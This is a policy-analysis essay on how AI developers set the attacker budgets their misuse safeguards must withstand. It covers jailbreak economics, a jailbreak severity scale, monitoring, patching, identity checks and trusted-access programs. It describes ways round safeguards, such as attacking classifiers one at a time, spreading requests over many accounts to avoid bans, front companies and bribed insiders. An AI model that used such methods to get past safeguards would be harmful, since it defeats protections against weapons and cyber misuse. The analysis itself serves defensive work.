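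Anthropic thinks private jailbreaks are rare, mainly because extensive red-teaming found only a limited number. Most of those seemed to make the model significantly less capable, and many exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one might also fix others that Anthropic hadn't found. This should make a hired team's job harder too.

Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers had found, but the fixes took longer than it had hoped. Slower fixes give a buyer more time to use the jailbreaks that a hired team produces. The firms that Anthropic pays to search private forums hadn't found any universal jailbreaks, but the company admits they may not have got into the right places.

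Anthropic also watches for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than its bounty, which was then up to $45,000. More than 100 hackers were active in the bounty program each month, and a rich buyer would have to outbid Anthropic for only one of them.

### Theft of weights involves different attackers

In February, Anthropic believed that most attackers would find it difficult to steal its model weights, except for sophisticated insiders and attackers backed by a nation-state. For novel weapons and automated research, it recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's security level 4 (SL4). The target depends on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by credible safety rules, so two countries that both followed such rules would not need to defend their models against each other.

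In 2025, Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of the attackers it planned to stop because, for known weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people having a model without safeguards. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and the few employees who could steal a model would add little to the number of people with one.

This makes sense if the danger grows with the number of people who have access. It works less well for novel weapons, where a single well-funded team could account for all of the danger. Anthropic recognizes this in its current recommendations. For automated research, it wants developers to guard against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the company's chief executive.

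Even a plan for low-skilled attackers can fail if it doesn't cover every way to access the model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report disclosed that many of the vendors who vetted contractors on its human feedback platforms, where the biology classifiers weren't running, couldn't have screened out even attackers seeking known weapons. These are the least capable attackers in Anthropic's biological threat models.

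### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) describe the attackers more briefly.

| Developer | First attacker in biology | Stronger attacker in biology | Thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | A well-resourced team | Most attackers now, with SL4 recommended later |
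| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training who want to make a known threat | Experts who want to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | A list of security controls, with no ranking of thieves by budget |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | None | RAND's SL2 for the biology threshold, rising to SL4 for fully automated AI research |

The three companies' rules on misuse exclude rich attackers implicitly. The first threshold depends on what a model does for people with limited skill or resources, and that is also the group a developer has to consider when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's first level doesn't mention money, so a novice in biology who has $1 million to spend on jailbreakers still counts as a novice.

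OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what the model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, rather than who is using it. This means OpenAI doesn't have to guess who the attackers will be, but the thresholds don't specify how much jailbreaking skill the safeguards have to withstand.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind share Anthropic's concern about competitors. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind notes that some protections are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

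### What governments ask developers to assume

Regulators mostly leave the choice of attacker to the developer. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk by its result, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, and doesn't specify the attacker's budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about theft, requiring developers who sign it to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. On misuse, the code calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and for tests that match what realistic misusers could do.

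UK AISI's guidance has a similar structure. A developer states which attackers and scenarios its safeguards must withstand, then collects evidence that they do. Critics can then challenge the developer's choice of attackers and scenarios. However, a developer that names only novices can follow the guidance and still be unprepared for a team of hired experts.

GovAI points out that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If those frameworks were vague about attackers, the laws were likely to be vague too, which may help explain why governments ask for so little here.

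### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers also have to decide which attackers matter when somebody reports a jailbreak. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

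- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. Reviewers assume the attacker already has the technique.
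- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the technique in the first place. One that is already public gets full marks.

If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, they add up the four scores to get a provisional level.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when reviewers score it. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had gotten a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Premise 4 requires this comparison between what the jailbreak provides and what the attacker could get without it.

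A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted person reported it and is keeping it confidential. The reasoning is that few people will use a technique if few people can find it. Because the levels are exponential, adding the scores roughly multiplies the harm each attacker could do by the number of attackers who could do it.

### Where the scale could miss a rich buyer

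Suppose for simplicity that every axis has a maximum of four points. Consider two jailbreaks, one that anyone can copy from a public forum and another that took five specialists six months.

| Axis | Public trick | Specialists' jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 4 |
| Breadth | 2 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

The public trick scores higher. Whether it is really more dangerous depends on how much damage the specialists' employer could do.

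Suppose 1,000 people try the public trick, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that a rich group has paid for the other jailbreak, and that its attack would succeed half the time. The expected damage from that attack is $1 million if success would cause $100 million in damage, and $20 million if it would cause $2 billion. The scale therefore ranks the two jailbreaks correctly only if a successful attack by the rich group would cause less than $500 million in damage, the point at which the expected damages are equal.

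These figures are invented, but they show what the scale is sensitive to. Counting likely attackers works well for ordinary cybercrime, where many people can each do moderate damage, but it can be badly misleading when one attacker could cause a disaster.

The discoverability score also doesn't account for the effect of money. Most people can't find a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work, but a buyer with $780,000 can pay for that work. A score of zero covers both jailbreaks that a trusted person is keeping secret, which attackers probably don't have, and jailbreaks that take months to find, which they might have.

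Several features of the scale reduce this problem. A zero for discoverability doesn't cancel the other scores, so a powerful and broad jailbreak can still get a high total. Reviewers can also raise the final level if they think the scores understate the real risk, but they can never lower it. Anthropic's suggested reasons for raising it include:

- a single output that is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software;
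- a weakness that Anthropic can't fix soon;
- a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with other known ones.

Anthropic's examples don't include a rich buyer, but it says the list is incomplete. In the example above, a reviewer who knew that a $2 billion attack was possible would have good reason to raise the level.

The zero is also more reasonable than it first looks because reviewers can only score jailbreaks they know about. Once someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can start fixing it, and the remaining danger is mostly that someone else has found it independently. The earlier figure for such rediscovery of software flaws was about 5.7% a year. The rate for jailbreaks could be higher, since many exploit overlapping weaknesses. But the rich buyer's secret jailbreak is never scored, so changing the scale would do little about it.

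### The case for designing against low-skilled attackers

People with basic technical skills far outnumber well-funded weapons teams. If even a tiny fraction of these people want to cause mass harm, blocking them prevents many attempts. A safeguard against them is also used every day, whereas one against a state program might never face the attack it was designed for.

Attackers with little expertise have the most to gain from AI. In a trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. People who could already score 90% alone would have had little room to improve. Everyone in the trial still made critical errors, so the model hadn't enabled them to make a weapon successfully.

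According to thezvi, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) extends this reasoning to well-resourced groups that want known weapons. It assumes AI wouldn't help these groups much because they could already make such weapons. If that is right, such a group would gain very little by hiring a jailbreaker.

Finally, stricter safeguards burden honest users. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, exploit development and security assessments of industrial control systems, which are ordinary work for some professionals. The classifiers also block many lower-risk requests as a safety margin. To stop every disguised request from a few skilled teams, a developer would probably have to widen that margin, and thousands of defenders would lose access to a useful tool.

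### The case against

Risk depends on both the number of attackers and the chance that each one causes a catastrophe. As thezvi summarizes it, the August report estimates the chance of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons by multiplying three probabilities. Each actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and there is then a 5% to 20% chance that it is released within a decade, either by the actor or by accident. Estimates of the total risk range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what those probabilities would give for about ten such actors.

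Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a novel weapon did only that much damage, the expected cost would be about $80 million a year at the low end of the range and $32 billion a year at the high end. If better safeguards against hired experts reduced the risk by 1%, they would be worth $800,000 a year at the low end or $320 million at the high end. At the high end, ten attackers would justify a great deal of spending and some inconvenience to honest users. thezvi thinks even the high end may be too low.

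Anthropic's view that well-resourced groups gain little from AI is also open to question. thezvi objects that making a task much easier matters even for people who could already do it, and that Anthropic's claim is nearly true by definition. A group counts as well-resourced in this sense only if it can already make the weapon. Many groups have money but no scientists, and they could gain as much from a model as any novice.

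Experts may benefit from AI too. On a test of practical virology questions with images, human experts scored 22.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. A multiple-choice test is very different from laboratory work, but the result suggests that the model can provide knowledge many virologists lack. As models improve, more experts will benefit from them, and safeguards designed for novices will address a smaller share of the risk.

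Skill is also a poor way to divide attackers when they can buy it. A novice who hires a jailbreaker still needs the model's help as much as before, but can now get past a safeguard whose designers assumed novices couldn't. Low-skilled people gain the most from the model's help, so they also have the most reason to pay for a jailbreak, which makes hired skill more worrying. Most of them couldn't afford $780,000, but one wealthy backer could pay for a jailbreak and share it with many of them.

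The burden on honest users depends on how a developer strengthens its safeguards. Blocking more topics affects everyone who works on them. A developer can make a classifier harder to fool on topics it already blocks without adding to that burden, although the two approaches are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic planned for skilled attackers when it blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch, which also blocked queries from ordinary biologists.

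## Which safeguards still work against hired experts?

Hiring experts works best against a safeguard that the attacker has to beat only once. After a team has spent $120,000 finding a universal jailbreak, each further answer costs little more than an ordinary query. Other defenses make the attacker pay again for each account, each attempt or each week of use. A few keep what the attacker wants off public sale, so there is no public product to attack.

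| Defense | What the attacker pays for | When | How a rich organization could reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on single interactions | Expert time to find a jailbreak | Once | Hire better experts |
| Batch-level monitoring and bans | Replacement accounts | Throughout the search and afterward | Spread the work over more accounts |
| Fast patching | A new jailbreak | Whenever the developer fixes the old one | Keep several jailbreaks in reserve |
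| Identity checks and trusted access | A believable identity | For each account or organization | Set up front companies |
| Withholding a capability | Theft, or help from an approved user | Before any use | Bribe an insider, or wait for another model to catch up |

### Layered classifiers

A classifier that judges each interaction alone mainly adds to the fixed cost of an attack. Developers can raise that cost by using several classifiers in a row. Suppose one attack in 100 gets past a classifier that reads requests, and one in 100 gets past another that reads answers. If the two make unrelated mistakes, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both.

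The attacker may need far fewer than 10,000 attempts, though, if they can tell which classifier stopped them. They can then work on one classifier at a time, at about 100 attempts each, and combine the results. UK AISI did something similar when it aimed Boundary Point Jailbreaking at the classifier and used an ordinary jailbreak on the main model.

Layers also help less if they have the same blind spots. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend independent filters for requests and answers, plus checks on the model's written reasoning and its internal signals. They say other developers already use publicly described methods that could have prevented the failures they found in Grok and Gemini. This is good advice against random search and copied jailbreaks, but a team with six months is harder to stop. UK AISI warns that better classifiers alone may not stop Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because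 it is a general search method, not a single trick that a developer can patch.

A developer could also hide from users whether a safeguard has acted, which would remove the feedback that such a search needs. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard, although it limited help with building frontier AI models, not weapons. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Honest users have good reason to object to hidden safeguards, since they can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or the safeguard.

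### Monitoring and bans

Batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many prompts, can help detect someone searching for a jailbreak. A student might send one blocked question about a virus, but almost certainly wouldn't send hundreds of thousands of slightly different blocked prompts. UK AISI recommends this monitoring as a defense against Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Anthropic also checks past traffic with slower systems, which can be more accurate than a classifier that has to decide within moments. These checks sometimes reveal jailbreaks that the classifier missed, but by then the user already has the answer.

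In the earlier cost estimate, banning accounts after 100 flags added $66,000 to every run of the automated attack. A rich attacker might spread the requests over more accounts so that each looks less suspicious, but this only works if the developer can't connect the accounts. Suppose the attacker uses ten accounts at a time, and the developer links them and bans all ten once they have 100 flags in total. The attacker then loses 33,000 accounts per run instead of 3,300, and the added cost rises to $660,000.

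Connecting accounts requires records of their activity. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A patient team working on a six-month project might never do enough in one month to look suspicious. But working slowly is expensive, because five full-time specialists at $150 an hour cost $30,000 a week even when they are waiting.

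### What weekly patching does to the price

A jailbreak works until the developer notices and fixes it. To fix jailbreaks, Anthropic uses a technique called jailbreak rapid response. A language model writes many variations on an attack the company has seen, and engineers train a classifier to block them. Anthropic reports that this substantially reduces the success of similar jailbreaks and helps somewhat against different ones. The fix for the technique Amazon found in Fable 5 took less than three weeks. Anthropic then said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

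Suppose a jailbreak takes 800 hours of expert work, which costs $120,000. The table compares a jailbreak that works for six months with one that the developer notices and fixes within a week. It leaves out the cost of queries and accounts.

| | Lasts 26 weeks | Lasts one week |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one jailbreak | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost per week of use | $4,615 | $120,000 |
| Jailbreaks needed for 26 weeks of continuous use | 1 | 26 |
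| Total cost of those jailbreaks | $120,000 | $3.12 million |
| Full-time specialists needed to keep up | None after the first jailbreak | 20 |

Faster patching makes each week of use 26 times as expensive. An OC3 attacker with $1 million could pay for eight jailbreaks, which would last eight weeks in total instead of four years. A team of five would also need four weeks to find each replacement, so it would have a working jailbreak only about a quarter of the time.

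Patching is much less effective against an attacker who has a cheap method for producing new jailbreaks. In the earlier estimate for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, weekly patches alone added only about $8,000 to the attacker's costs over six months, and bans after 100 flags alone added $66,000. Using both brought the total to $1.8 million, because patching forces the attacker to repeat the search and bans make each search expensive.

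A rich buyer could order several jailbreaks in advance and use them one at a time. This works best if the jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses, since a single fix might otherwise disable them all. The buyer could also ask so few questions that the developer never notices, and then patching quickly would hardly help.

An attacker who wants a single software exploit could finish long before the developer fixes the jailbreak, even if the fix takes only a week. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Interruptions would do much more to hinder a biological weapons project that needs dozens of answers over weeks or months.

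### Identity checks and trusted access

Identity checks raise the price of every account. In the earlier estimate, an attacker lost 3,300 accounts in one run and paid $20 for each replacement. If identity checks raised the price to $1,000, a single run would cost $3.3 million, more than three times an OC3 attacker's budget. The $1,000 figure is invented, but the example shows that a developer can make an attack much more expensive without improving its classifiers.

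Trusted access programs use similar checks to decide who gets capabilities that the public doesn't. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that refused less of their work, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized jobs such as authorized break-in tests. In OpenAI's example, the standard version refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but refused to use it on a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to use it. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that OpenAI wants the program to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

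Besides Project Glasswing, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, which gives other vetted professionals models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that the program would have three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1.

An approved account could be worth more to an attacker than a jailbreak, because it doesn't stop working when the developer updates a classifier. To get one, a rich organization could set up a front company with a real office and real security staff. Suppose this costs $200,000 and one attempt in four wins approval. The expected cost per approval would then be $800,000, about what five specialists would cost for six months.

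The front company would still face limits. OpenAI says its safeguards continue to block vetted defenders from activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Anthropic monitors customers it has exempted from classifiers and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. In 2025, it exempted only organizations that it had an established relationship with and that had a history of following its rules. A new front company has no such history, although a rich attacker might be able to buy a company that has one.

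Attackers can also steal an approved account. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security, presumably in part to prevent this. Organizations can instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing. Neither measure helps if the thief is an employee.

### Keeping a capability out of public products

Jailbreakers need access to a model. Before June 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos-class models only to selected organizations, so even a skilled outside team had no public version to attack. That changed when Anthropic began selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a biology or cyber request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, but a jailbreak that got past the classifier would still reach the stronger model.

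Governments can also restrict a release. In late June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called the limit temporary and expected wider availability within weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). A restriction that short gives defenders a head start but does little against an attacker whose project takes six months.

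A more lasting approach is to train a model without the dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data is promising, particularly against complex tasks such as weapons development. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, but people who have the weights can reverse it with fewer than 100 training examples. Removing knowledge suits biology better than cybersecurity, because many customers pay for the same coding skill that helps attackers.

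A well-funded attacker could still try to steal the restricted model's weights or bribe someone at an approved organization. They could also wait for open-weight models to catch up, which may take a year or less. Withholding a capability may therefore delay attackers by only about a year, but during that time a hired jailbreaker has little to work on.

### What honest users pay

Honest users notice false positives first. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, which mostly helped people with health and education questions. The public model still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, so it remains unsuitable for professional research. Even in its program for supporting scientists, Anthropic has limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models.

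Anthropic has also relaxed its cyber safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1* says programmers can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from letting the public use Fable to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them, so it is hard to tell how much comes from more accurate classifiers and how much from blocking fewer kinds of tasks.

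Mistaken bans are worse for users than mistaken blocks. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, ten of which belong to hired attackers. If its monitoring catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag about 1,000 honest users along with the nine attackers. Human review before each ban would protect most of those users, but the reviewers would have to read their conversations.

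The Stack reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention policy put off some enterprise customers. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for signs of misuse, but they send the warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

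Warning customers about misuse should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know. It could work badly if the customer is a front company, which would receive the warnings about its own misuse. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible customers, so this safeguard depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic selects them.

More than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, helped design the system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were self-selected large buyers, not a representative sample of the market. A small company may have different worries, such as whether it can afford to have someone review the warnings.

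Vetting gives large institutions a bigger advantage. Fifth Third, a large US bank, got into Glasswing by invitation, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organizations while it worked with the US government on expanding access at home and abroad. A foreign hospital or a two-person security firm may need the same help against the same hackers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership in the government's early-access program may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

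Large institutions are easier to vet because they have lawyers, compliance staff and long records, but a well-funded attacker can buy some of these too. Vetting may therefore exclude many harmless small users while letting in a few dangerous rich ones, unless the developer also checks what approved users do.

Admitting more small users would be fairer but would give attackers more people to bribe or impersonate. Suppose each approved organization has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking its access to an attacker. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with 50 organizations and about 86% with 2,000. A developer can reduce this problem by having several levels of access and giving most users only the capabilities they need.

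### Putting the attacker's budget in a safety case

A developer can state openly how much money an attacker would need to defeat its safeguards, for example in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers only novices with less than $30,000. Its main claim is that an AI assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm.

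The developer in the example hires red-teamers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long they take. Whenever it would have banned a red-teamer's account, it adds time to their score instead, because constant bans would slow the testing down. A separate team measures how hard it is to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the red-teamers can't use.

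The developer then calculates how much the safeguards slow an attacker down:

total time = r ÷ Q + E(r)

Here r is the number of answers the attacker gets, Q is the number they could get per day from an unguarded model, and E(r) is the time they spend evading safeguards to get all r answers. The assumption is that after this total time, the attacker is as likely to succeed as someone who had used an unguarded model for r ÷ Q days. If few attackers would persist for that long, the safeguards remove most of the risk.

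Suppose a project needs 60 answers and could use two a day, so it would take 30 days with an unguarded model. If a novice needed 300 days to evade the safeguards, the project would take 330 days, and most novices would probably give up. With the same model and safeguards, a hired team that found a universal jailbreak in 28 days would finish the project in 58.

The novices in the example couldn't afford that team, which costs $120,000. A developer who wanted to cover richer attackers might claim instead that nobody who spends less than $1 million over six months can get the 60 answers. Supporting this claim would require stronger evidence:

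- The red team would need the skills and resources that $1 million can buy, not just more than a novice has.
- The test of identity checks would have to include front companies and large purchases of stolen accounts, probably through expert estimates, since testers can't legally commit fraud.
- The developer in the example buys jailbreaks on the black market when they cost less than a novice might spend. To keep jailbreaks away from the richer attacker, it would have to be willing to pay far more.
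- The developer would have to reconsider its response time. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. Experts who had already done most of their project might need much less time.

Stating the attacker's budget lets outsiders see which attackers the developer has left out. A regulator who reads that a safeguard should withstand an attacker spending $30,000 can ask what happens at $120,000, but can't check a claim like "robust to persistent misuse."

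The figure could also look more precise than it is. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that very cautious assumptions could burden companies unnecessarily. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, as might happen with software exploits.

Testing alone would be an expensive way to support a high budget. At $150 an hour, the 148,000 hours of unsuccessful testing in the earlier calculation would cost $22 million, while the team it guards against costs $780,000. The developer would probably have to base much of its case on bans, patching and identity checks, because it can measure the cost of replacing an account or a jailbreak without years of failed attacks.
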